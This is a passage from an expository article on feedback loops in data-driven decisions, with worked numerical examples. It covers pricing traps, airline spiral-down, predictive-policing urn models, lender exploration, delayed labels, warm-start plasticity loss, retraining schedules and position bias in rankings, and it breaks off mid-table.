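Harrison and colleagues study a simpler seller, who offers each customer the price with the highest expected profit on that one sale and then updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Companies that price consumer loans commonly use variants of this policy. In the paper's main example, the chance of a sale at price p follows one of two lines:

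ρ₀(p) = 1.4 − 0.9p or ρ₁(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p

The best price is 0.78 under the first line and 1.33 under the second. The lines cross at a price of 1, where the chance of a sale is 0.5 under both, so a customer's response at that price gives the seller no information about which line is true. Let q be the probability the seller assigns to ρ₁. When q = 2/3, the price that looks best is 1. Each customer's response then leaves q unchanged, so the seller charges 1 forever. This price earns about 8% less than the best one if ρ₀ is true and about 6% less if ρ₁ is true.

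A seller who starts with a different belief can still get stuck at 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear demand the belief can't jump over 2/3, so a seller who starts at q = 0.5 ends at either 0 or 2/3. On average, a Bayesian's future belief equals the current one, so 0.5 = (2/3) × P(stuck), and the seller gets stuck with probability 0.75. If ρ₁ is true, the seller is certain to get stuck. In simulations, the average loss was worth about 27 sales after 500 customers and kept growing in proportion to the number of customers.

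Harrison and colleagues usually found such traps in their numerical experiments with various types of demand curve. A pair of S-shaped (logit) curves was an exception. The seller's preferred price jumped past the uninformative one as beliefs changed, and the total loss levelled off at about four sales. The lender's closed segment is an extreme case of a trap, because refusing everyone gives no information about repayment.

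### Self-confirming beliefs and wrong models

The lender is in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. The lender believes that the segment repays at a rate of 0.5, so it refuses applicants from that segment and never sees the repayments that would refute its belief. A related concept, Berk-Nash equilibrium, covers decision-makers who have only wrong models to choose from. They settle on the model that best fits the data from their own actions, and those actions are the best ones according to that model.

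Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) ask in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* whether built-in exploration prevents such outcomes. They study Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a model at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. When two candidate models recommend different actions, the long-run result depends on which model fits better under each action.

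One of their applications is a firm that misjudges how strongly customers react to prices. The numbers below are invented to match their formulas. The firm considers two models, an optimistic one with a demand of 12 at a price of zero and a pessimistic one with a demand of 8. In the first case, demand falls by 1 each time the price rises by 1, but both models assume it falls by 2. In the second case, demand falls by 2, but both models assume it falls by 1.

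| Case | Price | Model that recommends it | Sales, optimistic model | Sales, pessimistic model | True average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity too high | 3 | Optimistic | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Sensitivity too high | 2 | Pessimistic | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Sensitivity too low | 6 | Optimistic | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensitivity too low | 4 | Pessimistic | 8 | 4 | 7 |

When the firm assumes that sales are more sensitive to price than they are, sales at each price are closer to the prediction of the model that recommends that price. Charging 3 therefore produces evidence for the optimistic model, and charging 2 produces evidence for the pessimistic one. The firm eventually becomes almost certain of one model, and early luck helps decide which. If it settles on the pessimistic model, it earns 11 on average, when it could have earned 13.5 by charging 3. Thompson sampling doesn't prevent this because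 it explores less as the firm's beliefs become more certain.

When the assumed sensitivity is too low, the data from each price fit the other model better, so the firm alternates between the two prices indefinitely, even though demand never changes. Dai and colleagues also describe cases in which one model fits better at both prices, and the firm settles on it. Exploration therefore works reliably only if the set of models includes one close enough to the truth. The firm in the table would need to test its assumed slope, which neither of its models allows.

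### The airline spiral-down

An airline that sells a passenger a cheap ticket doesn't learn whether they would have paid the high fare if the cheap tickets had sold out. Airlines can reserve some seats on a flight for customers who pay the high fare. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) study what happens if some customers would pay the high fare but buy the low one whenever they can. If the airline forecasts high-fare demand from past high-fare sales, it underestimates that demand and reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers on the next flight. More customers then buy the low fare, and the next forecast is even lower.

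In a conference paper of the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) work through an example with 100 seats, a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7. The manager sets the protection level by Littlewood's rule, a standard method in the industry. Protecting one more seat gives up 0.7 in exchange for a chance of earning 1, so it pays as long as the chance that a high-fare customer wants the seat is above 0.7. The protection level L is therefore the point where

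P(high-fare demand ≤ L) = 1 − 0.7/1 = 0.3

The manager assumes that low-fare customers arrive first, then high-fare customers, with an average of 75 in each group. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 75, the rule gives a protection level of 70. In reality, about 50 customers who accept only the low fare arrive first, then 50 flexible customers, then 50 who buy only high-fare tickets. If the low-fare seats are gone before the flexible customers arrive, about 100 people want a high-fare ticket, and the optimal protection level is 95. Average revenue is about 96.5 at that level, 91 at the manager's level of 70, and about 71 with no protected seats.

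A manager who never updated the forecast would thus lose about 6% of the possible revenue. Kleywegt and colleagues then let the manager start from a protection level of 100 and update it after each flight, using the number of high-fare tickets sold. The update is meant to find the level that high-fare sales stay at or below on 30% of flights. It lowers the level when sales are at or below the current level and raises it when they are above. But as long as the low-fare seats sell out first, the airline can't sell more high-fare tickets than it has protected seats, so the update lowers the level even after a flight that sells every protected seat. In ten simulated runs of 2,000 flights, the protection level spiralled down towards its worst possible value.

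The sales records leave out people who wanted a high-fare ticket after the flight was full. If the manager counted them, the same rule would lead to a level of about 95 in this example, even with the wrong model of demand. This is because about 100 customers ask for a high-fare ticket once few low-fare seats are on sale, and the 30% point of a Poisson distribution with that mean is 95. But Kleywegt and colleagues warn that this correction doesn't prevent spiral-down in general, because the count still depends on how many low-fare seats were available. Their model is stylised and they offer no airline data, though they report that some practitioners know of the effect.

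### Patrols that follow past records

Police records have a similar gap if officers discover crime only where they patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) model this with an urn in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. A city has one officer and two regions, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching region and return the ball to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the city's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

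Suppose crime is equally common in both regions but 60% of the balls happen to be red. Region A then gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new balls. The expected share of red balls therefore stays at 60% instead of moving towards the correct 50%. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, so the share settles, but at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, about two thirds of runs end between 39% and 61%. A larger starting record narrows the spread of final shares around the starting share, even if that share is wrong.

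If the crime rates differ, the urn's mixture tends to shift toward the area with the higher rate. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When the urn holds equal numbers of balls for each area, the next ball added is black, the color for B, with probability 11/21, or 52%. The expected share of black balls rises from any starting mixture, and Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of patrols in B is 100%.

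The urn reaches its limit very slowly when the rates are so close, which makes this result less alarming than it sounds. If we ignore random variation and start from equal numbers, the number of black balls has to grow about 2,000-fold (2¹¹) before B has twice as many balls as A, and 31-billion-fold (9¹¹) before B gets 90% of the patrols. For regions this similar, chance and the starting record would matter far more in practice. A larger difference in crime rates or a shorter memory speeds up the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball with a 1% chance per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the region with more incidents was getting all the patrols, although its correct share was 56.7%.

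Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both match the true crime rates, the runaway effect in the urn disappears but a smaller error remains. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives region A 46.4% of the patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. In the Oakland example, the busier region gets 60% instead of 56.7%, and with a threefold difference in crime rates it would get 82% instead of 75%. These errors are modest, but the calculations assume accurate reports, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

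The correction discards some of the discovered incidents. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Let s be A's share of patrols and λ a region's crime rate. An A-ball enters the urn with probability s × λ_A × (1 − s) and a B-ball with probability (1 − s) × λ_B × s. Both probabilities contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A : λ_B, as they should. Reported incidents don't need this filter because they don't depend on patrols, but the police must count them at full weight in the region the officer didn't visit.

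With a 90:10 patrol split and equal crime rates, this correction would make the police discard 82% of the incidents they discover. They could instead keep every incident and weight it by the inverse of the patrol probability, a method from survey statistics that also works for rankings. Neither method helps if a region has no chance of being patrolled, because the police then discover no incidents there.

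### Simulated and real patrols

Ensign and colleagues also tested their correction on the prediction model behind PredPol, commercial software for directing police patrols. They trained the model on historical crime data from Oakland, then simulated patrols and new crimes, using estimated rates of drug use to generate the crimes. They simulated 300 years for each setting. With ordinary retraining, patrol shares varied wildly between runs. With the filtered data, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value.

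Field evidence on the same software is less clear about a runaway effect. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where PredPol marked 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the data behind the predictions, and officers began to receive a different set of squares. The software kept calculating the old set, so Jabri could compare squares that officers received before the change with squares that the old settings chose afterwards, which officers never saw.

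Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. Jabri also found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, and that patrols widened the racial disparity in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. In the urn model, a patrol can only add to a region's record, but real patrols also prevent crimes. The software in this jurisdiction used crimes such as robbery and vehicle theft, not traffic incidents, to make its predictions, so the feedback may well have weakened itself. A police force that used traffic or drug offences might see the opposite. Jabri similarly concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the crime types used for prediction. The study doesn't follow the predictions through repeated updates, so it can't show whether a runaway loop developed.

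### Random approvals and exploration bonuses

Exploration means taking some actions that the current model doesn't favour, to observe their outcomes. Suppose the lender stopped lending to the segment after five of ten loans were repaid, and now approves 20 applicants a month from that segment at random. If the true repayment rate is 0.7 and the lender learns the outcomes within the month, its estimate improves as follows.

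| Months | Random loans so far | Average estimate | Chance the estimate is still below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.63 | 23% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.67 | 6% |
| 6 | 120 | 0.68 | 1% |
| 12 | 240 | 0.69 | Under 0.1% |

A year of random approvals is therefore almost certain to correct the mistake. Loans that take longer to repay would delay the correction but not prevent it.

The cost depends on how many closed segments are really bad. Suppose a repaid loan earns €200 and a default costs €300, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.6. Loans then earn an average of €50 each in a segment with a rate of 0.7 and lose €50 each in one with a rate of 0.5. If one closed segment in five is good, as in the earlier calculation, making 240 random loans in each of five segments over a year loses €48,000 in the four bad ones and earns €12,000 in the good one, for a net cost of €36,000. If the good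 segment has 200 applicants a month, reopening it earns €10,000 a month and recovers that cost in less than four months. With only 20 applicants a month, recovery takes three years. The lender can reduce the cost by ending a trial early when the results are poor.

Defaults can also damage borrowers' credit records, and in each bad segment about 120 people would default on loans that the lender expected to be risky. Smaller loans would limit the harm to both borrowers and the lender. The lender also has to choose applicants at random. If loan officers pick the 20 most promising applicants, the estimate will be too high for the segment as a whole. If the approval probability varies between applicants, the lender needs to record it to weight their outcomes correctly. A random group can also serve as a holdout for monitoring.

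An exploration bonus directs loans to the segments the lender knows least about. The lender adds a margin for uncertainty, such as one standard error, to its estimate before comparing it with 0.6. After five repayments from ten loans, the standard error is 0.16, so the segment scores 0.66 and stays open. At the first check, this bonus reduces the chance of closing a good segment from 15% to about 5%, and a bonus of two standard errors reduces it to about 1%. The bonus shrinks as loans accumulate. If borrowers have repaid 50 of 100 loans, the standard error is only 0.05, and a bonus of one standard error no longer keeps the segment open. Many bandit algorithms also slowly increase the bonus for options they haven't tried recently, so that no closure is final. The disadvantage is that the lender takes the most risk in segments where it has little evidence.

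Exploration can be very cheap when the seller knows at which belief learning stops. In the pricing example with two demand lines, Harrison and colleagues changed the policy so that the seller charges an experimental price of 0.5 whenever the belief is within 0.3 of the trap at 2/3. With these settings, the seller lost the equivalent of about four sales on average over 2,000 customers, compared with about 105 for the original policy at the rate in the earlier simulation. The comparison makes exploration look somewhat better than it usually would, because Harrison and colleagues tuned the settings to an example in which the seller knows both possible demand lines. *Bayesian Dithering for Learning* (Huh, Kim and Lin, 2019) proposes a simpler rule for sellers of several products, which adds random variation to prices that would otherwise maximise immediate profit. A lender's experiments are usually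 more expensive than a shop's, because a default can cost most of the loan, while a badly chosen price costs only part of the profit on a sale.

### Inferring the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders can avoid the cost of random loans if they can infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but without assumptions they can infer very little from the data. The German bank in the first section rejected 59% of its applicants. Its records are compatible with any overall default rate from 1.7%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have.

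Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar applicants have similar repayment rates. Their constant L limits how much the repayment probability can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. For example, if accepted applicants with a certain profile repay at a rate of 0.65 and L is 0.15, applicants one unit away must have a rate between 0.50 and 0.80. The lender trains the model with the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and a worst-case loss within these bounds for rejected ones. If retraining with full data would converge to a stable point, this method stays within a fixed distance of that point. The distance is smaller when the lender accepts more people and when the bounds are narrower.

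They tested the method in a simulated lending market based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds. By the end, the average range for a rejected applicant was only 0.08 wide. The method came closer to the full-data solution than any alternative they tried, including simple retraining on accepted applicants. One alternative, a doubly robust estimator, which combines predicted outcomes with inverse-probability weights, diverged. They suspect this happened because a fixed threshold violates the estimator's assumptions. Under such a threshold, rejected applicants have no chance of acceptance, so no weighting of accepted applicants can represent them.

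The main experiments gave the simulated lender the true value of L. Setting it 50% too high or too low barely changed the final loss. But a real lender with a fixed threshold can't learn L from accepted applicants, because repayment rates might change much faster below the threshold than above it. If the lender sets L too low, the true rate may lie outside the bounds, and the guarantee no longer holds. In another experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated L from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

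*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, instead uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes and then corrects the fairness measure for that model's estimated bias. In partly simulated environments, its results came close to those of a decision-maker with access to all outcomes. The method still requires an estimate of how wrong the predictions are for people whose outcomes nobody has seen. A lender can check this estimate directly by making even a few loans at random.

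## Stale data: old training windows, late labels and weights carried over

Even a lender that approved every applicant would be training its model on past conditions, because its older records may be out of date and many of its newest loans have no final outcome yet. If the lender also starts each refit from the previous model's weights, the old data can affect the new model in ways that further training doesn't undo.

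### How much of the past to train on

Suppose the lender wants to know the current average of some quantity, such as its applicants' debt, and this average rises by d every month. Each month brings n observations with a noise variance of σ², and the lender averages all observations from the last w months. A longer window averages out more noise, which contributes σ²/(nw) to the expected squared error. But the typical observation in the window is about w/2 months old, so the estimate lags behind the true value by about wd/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

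σ²/(nw) + w²d²/4

Its derivative with respect to w is −σ²/(nw²) + wd²/2, which is zero at

w = (2σ²/(nd²))^(1/3)

With σ = 1, n = 100 and d = 0.01, this is the cube root of 200, or about 6 months. The table gives the errors in ten-thousandths.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 3 months | 33 | 2 | 36 |
| 6 months | 17 | 9 | 26 |
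| 12 months | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| 24 months | 4 | 144 | 148 |

Two years of data give a worse estimate than the latest month alone. The best window is six months, though windows of four and eight months are only 11 to 13% worse. The best window is shorter for a lender with more data, and eight times as many observations per month halve its length.

The lender usually doesn't know d, but it can still choose a good window. The algorithm in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones. If the longer window's average differs from a shorter one's by more than noise would explain, the longer window probably contains outdated data. When the drift per period is at most Δ, the best window is of order Δ^(−2/3), as in the formula above, and the algorithm achieves the same order of error as that window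 without knowing Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves a similar guarantee for a broad class of learning problems.

The formula assumes steady drift. If the data change once and then stay the same, a long window lowers accuracy at first but improves it once all the records in the window are from after the change. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports this pattern for an anomaly detector with windows of 100 to 2,000 records. After the drift, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the model with the shortest but ended up more accurate. The model with a 1,000-record window was clearly less accurate than the one with 2,000 but adapted much sooner, so the final system combines models with windows between 1,000 and 3,000 records.

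### Records made under an old policy

A long window can also keep an old policy in place. Suppose a lender offers new customers either a small or a large first loan, and its model picks the option with the higher average profit per customer in the records. Under the old policy, a large first loan earns €80 and a small one earns €50. The lender then tries a new policy of starting everyone on a small loan and offering reliable customers a second one. This policy earns €150 per customer. If p is the share of small-loan customers in the window who joined under the new policy, the recorded average for small loans is 50 + 100p, so the model picks them only if p is above 30%.

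If the number of small first loans is the same every month, then after one month of the new policy p is 33% in a three-month window but only 8% in a twelve-month window. With the longer window, small loans appear to earn €58, and the refitted model returns to large ones. The lender then collects no more evidence for the new policy, and the existing evidence drops out of the window within a year. The lender stays at a local optimum even though every figure in its records is correct. The recorded value of a small loan depends on what the lender did next, and in most of the records it did nothing. The lender can avoid the mistake by recording which policy handled each customer and estimating the value of a small loan separately for each policy.

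This example also assumes that the lender knows each customer's profit within a month. Most lenders have to wait much longer.

### Outcomes that haven't arrived yet

Much of the research on late outcomes comes from online advertising, where a model predicts whether a click will lead to a purchase (a conversion). A customer may buy days after clicking, so training data that labels every click with no purchase yet as a negative will contain some false negatives. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, call the resulting difference between training labels and eventual outcomes a feedback shift.

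Suppose 10% of clicks eventually convert and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days. Only 1% of clicks show a conversion after one day, 6.3% after ten days and 9.5% after thirty. If the advertiser trains on all clicks from the last 30 days, the recorded conversion rate is 6.8%, compared with 3.7% for a 10-day window. A shorter window reduces the error from drift but misses a larger share of conversions.

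The standard correction gives each record a weight. Let C be 1 if the click eventually converts, and Y be 1 if it has already converted when training starts. As *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, a record with features x and label y gets the weight

P(C = y | x) / P(Y = y | x)

Among 1,000 clicks that are ten days old, about 63 have converted and 937 haven't. The 63 positives get a weight of 0.10/0.063 = 1.59 and the negatives get 0.90/0.937 = 0.96, so the weighted totals match the eventual 100 conversions and 900 non-conversions. Yasui and Fujita prove that the method is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the data grow, and it beat an existing method in offline and online tests. But the weights depend on the eventual conversion rate, which is what the advertiser wants to predict. The advertiser has to estimate the weights from older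 clicks or from a model of the delay, and they will be wrong if customers start taking longer to decide.

Systems that train continuously need a simpler method. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes one by Ktena and colleagues, which records every click as a negative at once and adds a second copy, labelled positive, if the customer buys. With 1,000 clicks and 100 conversions, this eventually produces 1,100 records and an apparent conversion rate q of 9.1%, and calculating q/(1 − q) recovers the true 10%. The method also distorts the mix of customers, because those who buy appear twice. The advertising system in *Real Negatives Matter* (2021), which Alibaba has deployed, therefore adds a second copy of confirmed negatives too. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022), Chen, Jin and colleagues object that earlier weighting methods treat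 false negatives as real. Their method first estimates the probability that each recorded negative is false, which is about 4% in the example above.

For loans, the delays are longer, and the error makes new kinds of lending look safer than they are. Suppose 12% of loans default in every segment, spread evenly over the 24 months after the loan. Loans older than 24 months show the full 12%. In a segment that the lender opened six months ago, the average loan is three months old and only 1.5% have defaulted. If the training file counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as good, the new segment's default rate appears to be an eighth of its true value. A lender that responds by lending more there adds more young loans, which keeps the recorded default rate low for longer.

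Leaving out unfinished loans instead overstates the default rate, because nearly all loans that end within the first six months of a two-year term are defaults. A better estimate comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. In the new segment, 1.5% of loans defaulted over an average of three months, or 0.5% per month, which comes to 12% over 24 months. This assumes that the default rate in later months will be similar, which the lender can't check in a segment that is only six months old.

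### Starting from the old weights

When new data arrive, engineers can train a new model from random weights or continue training from the current weights (a warm start). If the model's loss is convex, as in logistic regression, both methods lead to the same minimum, and the warm start is usually faster. A neural network, however, can reach a different solution depending on its starting weights.

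In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) randomly split image datasets into two halves. They trained one model on one half until it converged, then on all the data. They compared it with a model trained on all the data from random weights. The table gives some accuracies on images that neither model had trained on. The ResNet is an 18-layer neural network, and SGD and Adam are two common optimisers.

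| Model | Dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | CIFAR-10 (photos in 10 classes) | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-100 (photos in 100 classes) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, Adam | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Drift can't explain these gaps, because both halves came from the same distribution. An engineer wouldn't notice the problem during training, since warm-started networks fitted their training data as well as networks trained from scratch. Even a few passes through the first half were enough to cause a gap, and when the images arrived in batches of 1,000, the gap grew with each batch. Ash and Adams found settings that closed it, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with the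 initial ones.

Ash and Adams suspect that a network with carried-over weights doesn't learn from the full dataset as a fresh one would because its gradients are unbalanced. Images it has already fitted produce small gradients, and new ones produce large gradients. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a factor λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before each round of training. With λ = 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of a fresh start and trained much faster.

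These experiments used neither data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images) nor learning-rate schedules, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in a CIFAR-100 experiment that used both. The experiment started with five classes of images and added five more at a time, keeping the old classes in the training data. At first, the network that continued from its old weights did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

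Dohare and colleagues call this declining ability to learn from new data loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. They also trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two classes of ImageNet images. A well-tuned network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

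Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the units that contribute least to the network's output. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so the network's predictions don't suddenly change. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced only about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, yet the network no longer fell behind one retrained from scratch.

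### Causes, resets and larger models

Researchers have proposed several causes of plasticity loss but don't agree on one. *SingularClip* (2026) highlights three:

- Some units become dormant, meaning that they respond to almost no inputs, so they receive almost no gradient and stop learning.
- Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, which may point in the wrong direction for new data.
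- In networks with normalisation layers, the effective learning rate can decline during training.

Some evidence suggests that dormant, or dead, units contribute to the loss of plasticity. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), the share of dead units correlated at −0.51 with final accuracy, compared with −0.11 for gradient size. That still leaves about three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Growing weights may also contribute, but *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) finds that weight size is an unreliable indicator of plasticity.

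Studies also disagree about remedies. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that normalisation prevents units from freezing and that dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, can separate units that have become duplicates. But Dohare and colleagues found that both methods made plasticity loss worse. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that normalisation works very well with a penalty on large weights, so the combination may matter more than either method alone.

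A full reset is safe only if the network can relearn what it loses. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web pages. Resetting all weights before the second phase gave worse results than simply continuing, even though the old weights had already lost some plasticity. Their own method makes a partial reset by replacing each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix W̃ whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1:

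W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

After this step, a matrix that stretched one direction threefold and shrank another to a tenth scales both equally, while the directions stay the same. In the language experiment, this worked better than either continuing to train the old weights or resetting them fully, and it adds less than 1% to training time. Han and colleagues assume that the old data are still available, and they tested only a model with about 100 million parameters.

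Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of text per turn. After each full rotation, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Practice on other languages helped at first and eventually hurt, and the turning point came later for larger models. For a model with P parameters, it came after about

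T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

turns. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a turning point after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These are long extrapolations, although Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that they agree with earlier results on models of those sizes.

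Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages at once, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes. No internal measurement tracked the decline in every model. For example, the 12-million-parameter model deteriorated most, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth rotation. The effects were fairly small. The study compares each model with its own earlier performance, so we can't tell whether a fresh model would have learned Vietnamese faster.

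For a deployed model, the speed of change may matter more. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on images of digits with random labels and repeatedly replaced the labels. When the replacements were abrupt, accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 sets of labels. When each replacement was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed almost perfect. They argue that an abrupt change can leave the weights stuck in a poor local minimum, whereas a gradual change moves the minimum slowly enough for training to follow it. Most drift in lending is probably closer to the gradual case, but Ash and Adams found that warm starts did damage even without drift, so a lender that uses them should still occasionally train a model from scratch as a check.

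### Measured ageing

Vela, Sharp and colleagues measured how models' errors change without retraining in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and fitted four types of model to each. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it after a random delay, and divided its squared error by the error at the time of training. Errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the combinations.

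The pattern depended heavily on the model. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In some cases the median error barely changed but the errors became more spread out, so the problem would not have been visible from the median alone. A weather model trained on three months of data had stronger seasonal swings in its errors, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. The window formula does not account for this risk.

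The 91% figure is the share of combinations that deteriorated and doesn't measure how fast they did. Vela and colleagues tested only models that predict a number, and they deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes. Eleven of the 32 datasets were share prices, which are a hard test for some methods. A random forest, for example, averages past outcomes, so it can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data.

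They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. That seems too strong, because a model with fixed weights always gives the same prediction for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the data change. Their results are better evidence that models differ in their sensitivity to changes in the data that are too subtle to notice in a plot of the outcomes.

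### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

Suppose retraining costs K, and each month of age adds c to the monthly cost of the model's errors. If the lender retrains every T months, its average monthly cost is about

K/T + cT/2

which is lowest at T = √(2K/c). With K = €5,400 and c = €300, the best interval is six months, at a cost of €1,800 a month. Retraining once a year would cost €2,250 a month and retraining every month €5,550, so here it is much worse to retrain too often than too rarely.

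A fixed retraining schedule suits steady drift, but if changes come in jumps, the lender will sometimes retrain needlessly and sometimes use a bad model for months. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the conventional alternative is to retrain whenever a detector finds a substantial shift. But retraining after a shift isn't always worth the cost. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a house-price model. If prices have changed for studio apartments but users ask about mansions, a new model will hardly improve the answers. A trigger based on accuracy avoids this problem but has to wait for outcomes, which can take years for loans. A sensible compromise is to set a maximum age for the model and retrain earlier if a trigger fires.

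Retraining can also do harm. If a lender grants a one-month payment holiday, hardly anyone defaults that month. If the model is retrained on the last six months of data, those misleading records affect every refit for half a year. Vela and colleagues add that automatic retraining may erase earlier learning, depend on the random seed or fail to converge, and that healthcare and other high-risk industries have mostly avoided it for such reasons.

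Under feedback, retraining more often can bring a bad result sooner. In the earlier example where each refit multiplied θ by 0.75 and the only stable point was the worst one, four refits remove 90% of the advantage of the best model. That takes four months with monthly retraining and four years with annual retraining. Retraining whenever a shift is detected can make this worse, because the last refit may have caused the shift, and each retraining then sets off the next. Before replacing a model, a lender can try the new one on a random share of applicants and keep the old one for the rest. The lender still has to wait for the loans to mature before comparing the two, and the comparison may miss effects that appear only when the new model is used for everyone.

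## Skewed data: what gets shown, clicked and collected

A ranking system can learn the wrong order even when it has fresh outcomes for every item it offers. Unlike a lender, which gets no outcomes for the applicants it refuses, it has some data on every item, but its ranking determines how many people see each one and therefore how many clicks each can collect.

### Clicks and positions

Suppose an online shop lists product A above product B, and half of the visitors who look at each product click on it. Visitors look at the first position 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The click rates are then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for B.

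A model trained on the raw clicks rates A three times as highly as B and keeps A on top, and next month's clicks confirm the order. The order is stable however appealing B is, because even if every visitor who saw B clicked on it, its click rate would be only 20%. Researchers call this distortion of clicks by position "position bias".

The shop corrects this by dividing each click rate by the examination probability, which is the probability that a visitor sees the item. Both 0.30/0.6 and 0.10/0.2 equal 0.5, so the two products have the same corrected click rate. This method is called propensity weighting, and the examination probability is the propensity. The police in the earlier example could use the same method by weighting incidents by the inverse of the patrol probability.

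The shop has to estimate the propensities, which it can do by showing the products in random order to a small share of visitors. When A moves from first to second position, its click rate drops from 30% to 10%. Its appeal hasn't changed, so the first position must get three times as much attention as the second. The shop needs only this ratio to rank the products. Guessing the propensities instead is risky because, if the shop assumed that visitors examine the second position 30% of the time, it would put B's appeal at 0.33 and keep B in second place.

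Propensities can become very small further down a list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, approximate the observed effect of rank n on clicks by n^(−0.8). If visitors examine the first position 60% of the time, this formula gives about 2% at rank 70. Weighting still gives the right answer on average, but each estimate is based on only a few clicks. The table assumes 1,000 page views and an appeal of 0.5.

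| Examination probability | Expected clicks | Weight of each click | Standard error of the estimated appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
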